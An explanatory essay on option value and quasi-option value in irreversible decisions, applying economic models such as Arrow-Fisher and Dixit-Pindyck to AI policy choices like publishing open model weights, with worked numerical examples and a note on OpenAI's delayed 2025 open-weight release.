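# Option value and irreversible choices in AI policy under uncertainty

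## Deciding now or after learning more

Option value, in economics, is the value of being able to decide later. It arises when someone is considering an irreversible step and expects to learn more about its consequences before long. Several decisions about artificial intelligence have this form. For instance, a company that has trained a capable AI model can publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, either today or a year from now. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, run them on private machines and train them further. If a serious harm comes to light during the year, a company that waited can still withhold the weights, an option it would have lost by publishing. A government deciding whether to permit publication is in the same position.

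OpenAI faced this choice in the summer of 2025, when it planned to launch an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer publishes) in mid-July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch without setting a new date so that staff could run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, added that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025), meaning that the company could not retire this model as it retires models that run on its own servers. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late. They were the company's first since GPT-2, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

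According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI simulated an attacker before publishing the two models' weights by training the larger model further to raise its skill at biological, chemical and cyber tasks. An internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the level the company labels "High". OpenAI was judging its own product, and a worse result might or might not have led it to keep the weights private. The test could affect that decision only because it came before publication. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

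Developers who favour openness accept that premise. Thinking Machines Lab publishes its own models, yet its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes release as irreversible and recommends choosing, step by step, the most open option that the evidence supports. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that owes much of its popularity to open weights, has adopted a similarly cautious formal policy. According to Inc. Russia, if a DeepSeek model matches the best closed systems in a dangerous field, the company must confirm a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights, and may delay publication if it cannot.

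### Why the higher value today can mislead

The usual way to settle such a question is to compare expected values. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because costs and benefits fall in different years, analysts also discount future sums by a fixed rate per year, so that at 10 per cent a benefit of 110 next year counts as 100 today. A project's net present value is its discounted expected benefits minus its discounted expected costs, and the standard rule is to go ahead whenever that value is positive.

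This rule compares going ahead now with never going ahead. It leaves out the plan to hold, which means putting off the irreversible step while keeping the ability to take it later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows why this matters with a simple example. A new technology costs 1 to adopt and is equally likely to return 2 or nothing. Its net present value is zero, so under the standard rule adopting it is no better or worse than rejecting it. Now suppose that next year everybody will know whether the technology works. A buyer who waits will pay only if it does, and so has an even chance of gaining 1 and no chance of a loss. That prospect is worth 0.5 next year, or about 0.45 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The gain comes from learning whether the technology works before paying for it, and does not depend on the buyer being risk-averse.

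The 0.45 advantage of waiting depends on both irreversibility and learning. Suppose the seller promises to refund the price next year if the technology fails. The buyer can then adopt today and recover the 1 in the bad case, so adopting today is also worth 0.45 and waiting has no advantage. Now suppose there is no refund, but the buyer learns nothing new by next year. A buyer who waits then faces the same even bet a year later, and it is still worth nothing on average.

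A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A company that keeps the weights and sells access to the model over the internet can largely reverse its decision by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model, so it can act on its best guess today and correct it later. Delaying publication has option value only if the developer can learn something in the meantime. If a harm appears only when thousands of strangers have the weights, a developer who waits a year in private learns nothing about it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the cost-benefit analysis handbook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

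According to the OECD chapter, some economists think uncertainty and learning matter more than irreversibility. In an all-or-nothing case like Traeger's, learning makes no difference without irreversibility, but few real cases are all-or-nothing. A cleared rainforest, for example, may grow back as a secondary forest with a different ecology. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility remains poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A more useful measure is the transfer cost, which is what one would have to pay to leave a course of action after taking it. It is zero for the buyer with a full refund, but no payment is large enough to undo the release of widely copied weights.

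Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that commitment makes later information less valuable, because someone in an inflexible position is less willing to respond to it. He adds that the better the information on its way, the stronger the reason to stay flexible. The prospect of better research on tropical forests is therefore a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may find that the forests are less valuable than people believe. The same is true of tests on an AI model. The case for waiting until the results arrive rests on the possibility that they will change the decision, not on a suspicion that they will be bad.

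This is still expected-value reasoning, because the buyer who waits picks the plan with the highest expected value from a list that includes waiting. Cost-benefit analysts nevertheless omitted the option to wait for a long time. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) acknowledges that generations of them, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their average, as though no further information would ever arrive.

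### Three ideas that share a name

In finance, an option is a right without an obligation. A call option, for example, is the right to buy a share at a set price. The developer of an unpublished model has a similar right to publish it, and uses up that right by publishing. Economists use "option value" for three different quantities, however, and writers often do not say which they mean.

The oldest concept of option value comes from the American economist Burton Weisbrod. In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), he argued that some goods consumed individually also have features of a collective good, and that society may do well to subsidise them where private firms cannot supply them at a profit. A park is the usual example, since people who may never visit it would still pay something to keep it available in case they want to. Later economists defined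 this value as the most a person would pay today for future access, minus the benefit the person can expect on average. Graham-Tomasi traces the difference to risk aversion, the preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average, and Fisher notes that it can be negative. Weisbrod's concept does not require anyone to learn anything between now and later.

Economists added learning to the analysis ten years later. In the early 1970s they were weighing dams and other projects against the wild land the projects would destroy, whose future worth was largely unknown. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticised studies of pollution damage for treating probable outcomes as certain. They then considered an area of wilderness that a planner could develop only once, and permanently, and whose true value would become clearer with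 time. They showed that a planner who recognises the chance to learn places an extra value on preservation, which a planner who ignores that chance misses. This extra value, which they called quasi-option value, is the value of what the planner will learn, given that the planner has not yet taken the irreversible step. It is never negative, since a planner can always disregard news, and it does not depend on risk aversion. In the same year the French economist Claude Henry published his account of the irreversibility effect, the result that the prospect of learning makes a decision-maker commit less to an irreversible course today.

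Few studies have measured how large option value is in practice, and their results differ. The OECD chapter reports two of them. Erwin Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right, for example by counting the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Jay Corrigan, Catherine Kling and Jinhua Zhao surveyed people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation respondents would need for committing at once instead of spending a year learning more came to over three-quarters of what they were willing to pay on average. That survey had only 158 respondents, so its figure is shaky, and the two studies measure somewhat different things. A claim that option value must dominate a decision, in AI or elsewhere, needs evidence from the case at hand.

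Investment theory took up the same problem in the 1980s. Ben Bernanke published a concept of option value for investment in 1983, and *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguished it from Arrow and Fisher's. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the work on irreversible investment together in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They consider a firm deciding whether to sink money into a factory while the future price of its product is uncertain, and treat the opportunity to invest as a call option on the factory. Their book made real option value a standard quantity. It is the gain from being able to wait and then choose, compared with having to choose now or never.

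Fisher thought this was the same as quasi-option value, since the chance to postpone is worth something in Dixit and Pindyck's model only because the firm learns while it waits. But he compared the two in a simplified version of the model, and Paul Mensink and Till Requate showed in 2005 that they are not equal in general. The difference is pure postponement value, the gain or loss from acting later when nobody learns anything in between. It can be negative, most obviously when each year of delay loses a year of benefits. It can also be positive, because an action may do more good if taken later, as the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out.

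Traeger shows that a positive real option value always means that waiting is better, whereas quasi-option value can be positive even when it is right to act at once, because the loss from delay can exceed the value of what one would learn. So the remark that holding back a model's weights "has option value" is nearly always true in Arrow and Fisher's sense, quasi-option value, but it doesn't show that holding them back is the better choice. Quasi-option value also shouldn't be added as a separate benefit, because an analyst who has compared every plan, including waiting and then choosing, has already counted it.

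Economic models of AI adoption began to draw on this work in 2023. Some concern a whole society taking up a technology whose harms emerge gradually, and others concern a single firm timing its spending. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm with three options. It can deploy AI now, paying a cost it can never recover, and earn from present capabilities plus some share of later progress. It can wait, which ties up no capital but teaches it nothing about its own use of AI. Or it can run a pilot for a limited sum, learn from it, and deploy later only if that looks profitable. The pilot option marks a difference from the older wilderness models, in which people learned more about the land over time whether or not anyone touched it. A firm may have to use AI a little to find out what AI is worth to it.

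### The AI choices and what decides them

Three kinds of AI choice make this problem serious. The first is deployment, when firms or public services rebuild their work around a system until they would struggle to do without it. The second is the release of a model's weights. The third, which is easier to overlook, is letting existing capacities lapse. A society can lose its ability to stop using a system if it loses the people and institutions that could switch it off or do its work by hand. It can also lose its ability to restart AI research if it disperses teams that a later government may want back.

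In each case the answer depends on four quantities. The transfer cost determines how much harm a mistake can do after it is discovered. The value of learning depends on how likely a harm, if real, is to be discovered before the next decision, and on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, observed that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, independently of development. If it arrives only through use, the argument for waiting weakens and may even reverse.

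Waiting also has drawbacks. Society forgoes the technology's benefits in the meantime, the opportunity to act may pass, and the delay itself can do lasting damage. The OECD chapter makes this point about global warming, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but postponing the cuts also does irreversible damage to the climate.

The value of waiting also depends on what rivals do. OpenAI's staff concluded that their release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most of their tests at least one existing open model came close to the version they had deliberately made more dangerous. A developer in that position protects little by holding back its model. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Goldman saw the August release partly as a response to the open models that Chinese developers had been releasing since January.

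## Quasi-option value in a two-period decision

It is easier to see how much the prospect of learning is worth with one decision-maker who chooses twice and has no rivals. Arrow and Fisher used the example of a tract of wilderness, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Economists now usually treat the two as a single model and present it in Hanemann's simpler form.

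### The model

A planner decides how much of the land to develop in the first period and how much in the second, seeking the highest expected total benefit over both. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, assume that development is irreversible and that the planner knows its benefits in the first period but not in the second. They also assume that benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. They say they make this assumption mainly because it gives clear-cut results.

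Fisher and Hanemann then compare two situations. In one, the planner learns nothing between the periods and may as well make both choices at the start. In the other, the planner learns the true second-period benefits before making the second choice, whether or not any land has been developed. They defend this last assumption by pointing out that the main uncertainty is how the land's species might be useful, and biologists learn that by studying the species, not by clearing their habitat.

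The planner is risk neutral, which means the planner cares only about the expected payoff and not its spread. Fisher and Hanemann note that benefits could also be measured in satisfaction instead of money, which would allow for risk aversion.

The decision whether to publish a model's weights fits this framework quite well. Publishing them corresponds to developing the land, and withholding them for now corresponds to leaving it wild. The all-or-nothing assumption suits weights better than forests, although a developer who opens access in stages has choices in between.

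### A release worked through

In this example, a developer has a finished model whose weights are still private. There are two periods, and the developer does not discount the second. Each period in which the weights are public brings +10 if the release is safe, which has probability 0.8, and −30 if it is harmful, which has probability 0.2. A period in which the weights are private brings 0. These numbers are invented and measure net benefit to society in arbitrary units.

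Releasing the weights has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period. Nobody can take the weights back, so releasing now covers both periods and has an expected value of 4. A developer who holds during the first period gets nothing in that period, and the expected value of the second depends on whether the developer has learned anything by then.

| Plan | Total if safe (0.8) | Total if harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
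|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Hold, learn nothing, release in the second period | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Hold, learn the truth, release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Hanemann's definition of quasi-option value compares the last two rows:

quasi-option value = value of holding with learning − value of holding without it

In this example the quasi-option value is 8 − 2 = 6, all of which comes from the harmful case. A developer who learns that the model is safe releases it in the second period, as the uninformed developer would have done. There is a 0.2 chance that the developer learns the model is harmful and avoids a loss of 30, which gives an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6.

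A developer who ignores the prospect of learning values releasing now at 4 and releasing a period later at 2, and so releases now for a gain of 2. That calculation omits the quasi-option value of 6. Since 6 is larger than 2, the developer should wait, which is worth 4 more on average than releasing now.

More generally, let X be the payoff from publication in the second period, here +10 or −30. A developer who will know X before choosing gets the larger of X and 0 in each case, so holding is worth the average of max(X, 0). A developer who will not know X has to make one choice for all cases, so holding is worth max(average of X, 0). The first value is never smaller than the second, because a developer who knows X can still make the same choice in every case. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

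Releasing now is worth 4 with or without learning, since a developer who has published has nothing left to decide. The prospect of learning therefore raises only the value of holding, so it can turn a decision to release into a decision to hold, but not the reverse. Fisher and Hanemann prove this only for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need modifying when intermediate levels are possible, and in 1980 Larry Epstein worked out the conditions under which the result remains true.

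### How good the learning has to be

Few tests reveal the whole truth within one period. Let L be the learning chance, the probability that the developer discovers a harm, if there is one, before the second decision. Assume for the moment that tests never raise a false alarm. Three things can then happen to a developer who holds:

- The model is safe, nobody finds anything, and the developer releases it. This contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8.
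- The model is harmful and the developer finds out. The weights stay private, which contributes 0.
- The model is harmful and nobody finds out. The developer releases it, which contributes −0.2 × (1 − L) × 30, or −6(1 − L).

The total value of holding is 8 − 6(1 − L), or 2 + 6L. Quasi-option value is 6L, the part that depends on learning. Releasing now is worth 4, so holding is better only if 2 + 6L > 4, which means L must exceed one third.

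A developer who holds off publishing in the first period gives up an expected benefit of 8 and avoids an expected harm of 6, for a net loss of 2. With probability L, the developer learns enough to avoid the second period's expected harm of 6 as well. Holding therefore breaks even when 6L = 2, so the threshold is L = 1/3. With other payoffs, the threshold is the expected benefit per period divided by the expected harm per period, minus one, which here is 8/6 − 1.

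If L is zero, quasi-option value is also zero, and a developer who holds loses 2. This is nearly the case if the weights sit on a private server for a year and nobody examines them. At L = 1/4, holding is worth 3.5 and releasing is still better. At L = 1/2, holding is worth 5 and is better by 1.

L also determines how much a year without a discovery should reassure the developer. If L is one half, such a year lowers the probability of harm from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. If L is one quarter, the probability falls only to about 16 per cent. The developer releases in both cases, but with the weaker tests most of the original risk remains.

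False alarms raise the value of L needed to justify holding. Suppose tests wrongly flag a safe model with probability f, and the developer withholds any model they flag. Each false alarm loses a benefit of 10, so holding is worth 2 + 6L − 8f. If f is 10 per cent, L has to exceed about 47 per cent, rather than 33 per cent, for holding to be the better choice. To justify a delay, testers therefore need to show that their tests would probably catch a real harm and would seldom flag a safe model.

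This analysis assumes that the developer would act on bad news. In the bottom row of the table, the value of 8 depends on a harmful model staying private in the second period, but a developer who has promised investors a launch date might publish anyway. If bad news would stop the release only half the time, a learning chance of 1/2 is equivalent to a chance of 1/4, which is below the threshold. The case for waiting then depends as much on the willingness of the developer or a regulator to stop a harmful release as on the quality of the tests.

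### Information that could change the decision

A numerical example with two tests of modest power shows why information has value only if it could change the decision. Each test is equally likely to return a reassuring or a worrying result.

A reassuring result from the weaker test lowers the probability of harm from 20 per cent to 16, and a worrying result raises it to 24. At 24 per cent, a period of publication still has a positive expected value, 7.6 − 7.2 = 0.4, so the developer would release after either result. Holding is then worth 2, the same as without a test. The developer would learn more about the model from this test, but the test has no value for this decision.

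The stronger test moves the probability to 10 or 30 per cent. The developer would now not release after a worrying result, because at 30 per cent a period of publication is worth −2 on average. Holding is worth half of 6 plus half of 0, or 3. Quasi-option value has risen to 1, but this is less than the 2 lost by waiting, so the developer should still release now. Waiting would break even if a test of this form moved the probability to 5 or 35 per cent.

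Graham-Tomasi generalizes this comparison. Better information leads people to revise their beliefs by more, and a more informative source is never worth less, whatever the payoffs. He cites David Blackwell's 1951 proof that if one test gives the same readings as another with noise added, no decision-maker can do better with the noisy one.

The scope for news to change the decision also depends on the developer's initial beliefs. The next table varies the probability of harm, with full learning (L = 1) and everything else in the example unchanged.

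| Probability of harm | Release now | Hold, no learning | Hold, full learning | Quasi-option value | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | Release now |
| 10% | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 | Release now |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Hold |
| 30% | −4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Hold |
| 50% | −20 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Hold |

Quasi-option value is small when the developer is nearly sure the model is safe, and it shrinks again as harm becomes very likely. It peaks at 7.5 when the probability of harm is 25 per cent, the point at which an uninformed developer would be indifferent between publishing and never publishing. Below 25 per cent, the uninformed developer would publish, so learning is valuable because it may prevent the release of a harmful model, whereas above 25 per cent the developer would keep the weights private for good, and learning is valuable because it may show that the model is safe.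 At 30 per cent, for example, quasi-option value is 7 units, all from the chance of learning that the model is safe.

Quasi-option value is positive in every row, but it changes the decision only when the probability of harm is 20 per cent. At 30 per cent and above, an ordinary comparison of expected values already rules out releasing now. At 10 per cent and below, releasing now is still the better choice, even though the truth would be known within a period. With full learning, the prospect of new information changes the decision only if the probability of harm is between about 14 per cent (one in seven) and 25 per cent. If L is one half, the range shrinks to between 18 and 25 per cent.

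Larger harms shift this range towards lower probabilities. If a harmful release caused a loss of 1,000 per period instead of 30, the prospect of full learning would change the decision when the probability of harm was between roughly 0.5 and 1 per cent. Longer horizons widen the range, because one period of delay gives up a smaller share of the release's life. In the two-period case, it gives up half. With a loss of 30 per period, if the weights would be in use for ten periods and the truth came out after the first, holding would be better at any probability of harm above about 3 per cent.

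Fisher and Hanemann put dollar values on the same mechanism in a partly hypothetical example about corn. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders hoped to use it to develop a crop that farmers would not have to replant each year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the habitat had a one-in-four chance of any future benefit, up to $6.82 billion, while developing the land had a 90 per cent chance of a benefit, up to $7 billion. On average, future development was worth $3.11 billion and future preservation $0.76 billion.

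A planner who considered only average values would expect to develop the land in the second period, and so would develop it now for any first-period gain. But the wild plant might turn out to be worth more than the development, and the chance to find out was worth $328 million. By this estimate, the planner should develop now only if the first-period gain exceeded that amount. The figure depends heavily on the probabilities, which were assumed for illustration, but it shows that waiting can have value even when preservation is worth less than development on average.

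### Common misreadings

In 1984 the economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. His model had the same structure as the release example, with two periods and a choice between developing and waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* that he had calculated a different quantity, the net advantage of holding, which is the value of holding with learning minus the value of developing now. The net advantage can be negative. In the release example it is 8 − 4 = 4 and quasi-option value is 6, so confusing the two does not change the sign. At a 10 per cent probability of harm, however, the net advantage is 9 − 12 = −3, while quasi-option value is still positive, at 3.

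Quasi-option value is also distinct from the value of preservation itself. In the example, keeping the weights private brings no benefit in itself, and the entire value of holding, 8, comes from releasing a safe model later. Someone who thinks that secrecy is good in itself, or that a forest has value beyond its uses, has a further reason to hold, which the analyst should count separately.

Another mistake is to treat quasi-option value as a penalty on every irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann explain that Arrow and Fisher introduced it as a notional tax on development for a planner who ignores the chance to learn. If a developer ignores that chance, a tax of 6 lowers the value of releasing now from 4 to −2. That is less than the 2 from holding, so the developer correctly holds. A developer who has already worked out that holding with learning is worth 8 doesn't need the tax.

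Subtracting quasi-option value from the value of releasing now can reverse a correct decision when the value of holding already includes learning. If the probability of harm is 12 per cent, releasing now is worth 10.4 and holding with full learning is worth 8.8, so the developer should release. An analyst who subtracts the quasi-option value of 3.6 from 10.4 gets 6.8, which is less than 8.8, and wrongly concludes that the developer should hold.

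Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, and that nobody can estimate it beforehand and use it as an input. It is still useful for correcting studies that left out learning.

Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value of doing so exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Simple option value is the value of being able to release in the second period even without any news. In the example, with L at one half, quasi-option value is 3 and simple option value is 2, so holding is worth 5. Releasing now has a net present value of 4, so the developer does better to hold. Comparing that 4 with quasi-option value alone would wrongly favor release, because it leaves out the simple option value.

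The model doesn't rule out irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher wrote that such a step may still be worth taking, because irreversibility only lowers its benefits, which a planner then weighs against the costs "in the usual way". Even when holding is the better plan, it usually ends in a release. In the main example with full learning, a developer who holds publishes one period later with probability 0.8. With L at one half, the probability is 0.9.

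In Traeger's example, whether to wait depends on how much the buyer discounts future gains. A technology costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. Adopting it today is worth 1 on average. Waiting a year and adopting it only if it works is worth 1.5 on average in next year's terms. Waiting is therefore better unless the buyer values a gain next year at less than two-thirds of the same gain today.

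Quasi-option value also differs from the price a developer should pay for a test. It is what the information is worth to somebody who has already decided to hold. In the main example, the developer would release now and get 4 without any prospect of learning, but would hold and get 8 with full learning. The chance to learn is therefore worth 4, while quasi-option value is 6. Quasi-option value is at least as large as the ordinary value of information, and often larger. At a 10 per cent probability of harm, the test is worth nothing because the developer will release in any case, yet quasi-option value is still 3. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, criticised economists who treated the two values as the same.

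The distinction matters when measuring option value with surveys. Fisher and Hanemann suggested asking planners what they would pay to know the future benefits before their next decision, assuming that they don't develop now. A developer in the main example should answer 6. Without that assumption, the right answer would be 4. Fisher and Hanemann add that the most a planner would pay for the information can differ from the least the planner would accept for going without it, so the choice between those wordings matters too.

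Finally, some sources use "quasi-option value" for a different quantity. In the OECD chapter, it is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of two immediate commitments, acting now or giving up the option for good. In the example, this gives 8 − 4 = 4, which is Dixit and Pindyck's real option value, not quasi-option value as Hanemann defines it.

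## The investment threshold of Dixit and Pindyck

The developer in the release example chooses at two fixed dates, but most investors have no such timetable. A firm that owns an oil field can develop it this year or in ten years, and the value of the developed field keeps changing. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book analyzes how valuable a project should become before such a firm invests.

The basic model comes from McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. A firm can invest at any date in a project whose value V changes at random, but it must pay a sunk cost I, which it can't recover. In an earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) give the example of a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Construction would permanently damage the park's ecology, whereas the government can reverse a decision to defer at any time. The government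 should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and the model shows how large that margin should be.

### From a moving value to a threshold

McDonald and Siegel assume that V follows geometric Brownian motion. Over any short interval, V changes by a small random percentage around an average growth rate. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of these percentage changes over a year. The firm always knows the project's current value, but however long it waits, it never knows the future value.

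The interest rate, r, and the payout rate, δ, also matter. The payout rate is the share of the project's value that a firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates this with an apartment building. Its owner collects rent, but someone who only holds the right to buy it does not.

To find the best moment to invest, suppose the firm picks some value C, higher than V is today, and plans to invest when V first reaches it. The firm will then gain C − I, but at an unknown date. A dollar payable on that date is worth (V/C)^β today, on average, where β is a number that depends on r, δ and σ. The right to invest is therefore worth

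(C − I) × (V/C)^β

A higher C means a larger gain, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may never get it. Take a project that costs 1 and is worth 1 today, with β equal to 2. If the firm plans to invest when V reaches 1.5, its right to invest is worth 0.22. Planning to invest at 2 raises this to 0.25, and planning to invest at 3 lowers it to 0.22 again. The best threshold is 2. The general solution, usually written V*, is

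V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

Pindyck reaches the same rule by another route. He writes F for the value of the right to invest. While the firm waits, the right pays no income, so its expected growth has to match the return the firm could earn elsewhere. This gives an equation for F:

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

Three conditions then determine the solution. The right is worthless if V falls to zero. At the threshold, it is worth what the firm gains by investing, V* − I (value matching). F and the gain from investing must also rise at the same rate at that point (smooth pasting). If the two curves met at an angle, the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later.

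In the example with β equal to 2, the right to invest is worth 0.25 when V is 1, although investing at once would gain nothing. When V is 1.5, investing at once gains 0.5 but the right is worth about 0.56, so the firm should still wait.

### Three cases

The next table shows the threshold for three sets of values.

| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | β | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
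| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2 × I |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | about 3.7 × I |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | about 1.4 × I |

The first case is Pindyck's standard one. Under the ordinary net present value rule, the firm would invest as soon as the project was worth its cost, but here it should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel offer the rule of thumb that the threshold is twice the cost whenever V has no tendency to grow and σ² equals the interest rate. The 20 per cent volatility is about that of the American stock market at the time, and Pindyck considers it conservative for many projects.

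Doubling the volatility raises the threshold to 3.7 times the cost. It also makes the right to invest more valuable, so a firm can be worth more while it builds less. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

In the third case, a firm that waits gives up 8 per cent of the project's value each year instead of 4, and the threshold falls to 1.4 times the cost. If this payout rate were extremely high, waiting would be pointless and the ordinary rule would apply. A firm facing a rate of zero would never invest, because it would lose nothing by holding the right. McDonald and Siegel found that waiting can be worthwhile even for a project expected to lose a quarter of its value within a year, with a threshold as much as 20 per cent above the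 cost.

The effect of the interest rate depends on what else stays the same. If r doubles to 8 per cent and the payout rate stays at 4, the threshold rises from 2 to about 2.8 times the cost, because a future payment has a lower present value. If V's average growth stays at zero instead, the payout rate must also rise to 8 per cent, and the threshold falls to about 1.6. Pindyck describes the first effect and McDonald and Siegel the second. A government that starts to discount the future more heavily, without changing its forecast of a project's growth, is in the second case and should act sooner.

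### Why only bad news counts

Pindyck also gives an example with a single year of uncertainty. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money, so the firm should wait. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642, so the factory must be worth about 1.7 times its cost.

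Building now earns the firm $100 from this year's sale but has two disadvantages. If the price rises, the firm has paid for the factory a year earlier than it needed to, losing interest worth about $73. If the price falls, the firm has paid $800 for a factory whose later sales are worth only $500. Each price change has a probability of one half, so the disadvantages cost $36 + $150 = $186 on average, or $86 more than the sale brings in.

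The gap between the value of waiting and the value of building now doesn't depend on the high price. If the high price were $300 instead of $150, building now would be worth $1,050 and waiting $1,136, and the gap would still be $86. A firm that waits loses this year's sale, but it still benefits in full from the high price if the price rises. If the low price were $40 instead of $50, however, building now would be worth $250, waiting would still be worth $386, and the gap would grow to $136.

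In 1983 Ben Bernanke used the term "bad news principle" for the idea that only the possible unfavourable outcomes of an irreversible investment affect the choice between investing now and waiting.

It is consistent with McDonald and Siegel's explanation that volatility makes the right to invest more valuable because the holder gains from large rises in V and is protected against large falls. Their explanation concerns the value of the right, not the decision to invest. Suppose the possible widget prices are $160 and $40, so that the average is unchanged. Building now is still worth $300, since the higher high price offsets the lower low price. The firm that waits benefits from the higher high price and avoids the low one, so waiting is now worth $436.

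The release example works the same way. If the model is safe, the developer gets the second-period benefit of 10 whether it publishes the weights in the first period or the second. If that benefit were 100, releasing now would be worth 76 and holding with full learning would be worth 80, so holding would still be better by 4. The prospect that a model will prove extremely useful later is therefore no reason to publish it today. The choice depends on whether the benefit people would get during the delay outweighs the harm that a delay would allow the developer to avoid.

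The principle holds only if waiting preserves the good outcome in full. It fails if testers may wrongly flag a safe model, because a developer who waits may then lose the later benefit, and a larger benefit means a larger loss. It also fails if a rival may take the opportunity first.

### How the two option values fit together

Real option value is the gain from being able to wait instead of having to choose now or never. In the widget example, it is $386 − $300 = $86. In the release example with full learning, real option value is 4 and quasi-option value is 6.

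Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, account for the difference by splitting real option value into two parts:

real option value = quasi-option value + pure postponement value

In the release example, a developer who releases now gets 4 and one who holds and learns nothing gets 2, so the pure postponement value, the effect of delay alone, is −2. Adding the quasi-option value of 6 gives a Dixit-Pindyck option value of 4.

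Traeger points out that the equation is a special case. It holds if waiting is the best plan and releasing now would be better than never releasing. The next table applies it to the release example with full learning, using three probabilities of harm.

| Probability of harm | Quasi-option value | Pure postponement value | Sum | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| 20% | 6 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
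| 30% | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, the developer should release now. The sum is negative, but real option value is zero because the developer doesn't have to use an option to wait. At 30 per cent, the sum overstates real option value because it includes the loss of 4 that the developer avoids by not releasing now. A developer without an option to wait could avoid the same loss by never releasing, so real option value is only the further 7 that waiting adds.

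Traeger recommends real option value for deciding whether to go ahead, as a regulator must when choosing to approve or postpone a release. Quasi-option value is more useful for finding ways to improve the decision, because it separates the benefit of learning from the losses caused by delay.

Suppose the learning chance in the release example is one half. Quasi-option value is then 3 and pure postponement value is −2, so waiting is better by 1. Better tests that raised the learning chance to three-quarters would add 1.5 to quasi-option value. Giving researchers supervised access to the private model would instead raise pure postponement value, from −2 to −1 if the access brought society a benefit of 1 during the first period. A government that can fund only one of these measures needs to know both quasi-option value and pure postponement value, and real option value alone does not show them.

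### Sudden jumps and the race to build AGI

The smooth changes in McDonald and Siegel's main model describe AI research poorly, because one research result can make years of work valuable or worthless. McDonald and Siegel also consider an extreme version of such a shock, in which the project's value may drop to zero at a random date. Their example is an innovator who is waiting to launch a product when somebody else launches a better one.

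Dixit and Pindyck show that a yearly chance of the project's value collapsing has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. In the standard case, a 4 per cent chance lowers the investment threshold from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost. The firm should not wait as long, because the opportunity may vanish.

This result depends on an assumption about average growth. McDonald and Siegel leave the project's growth before a collapse unchanged, so the added risk makes the project worse on average. If V instead grows by 4 per cent a year until the collapse, which exactly offsets the risk, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost, because a firm that is still waiting when the collapse comes has not yet spent the money. The risk of collapse can therefore be a reason to hurry or to wait, depending on whether the estimate of average growth already includes it.

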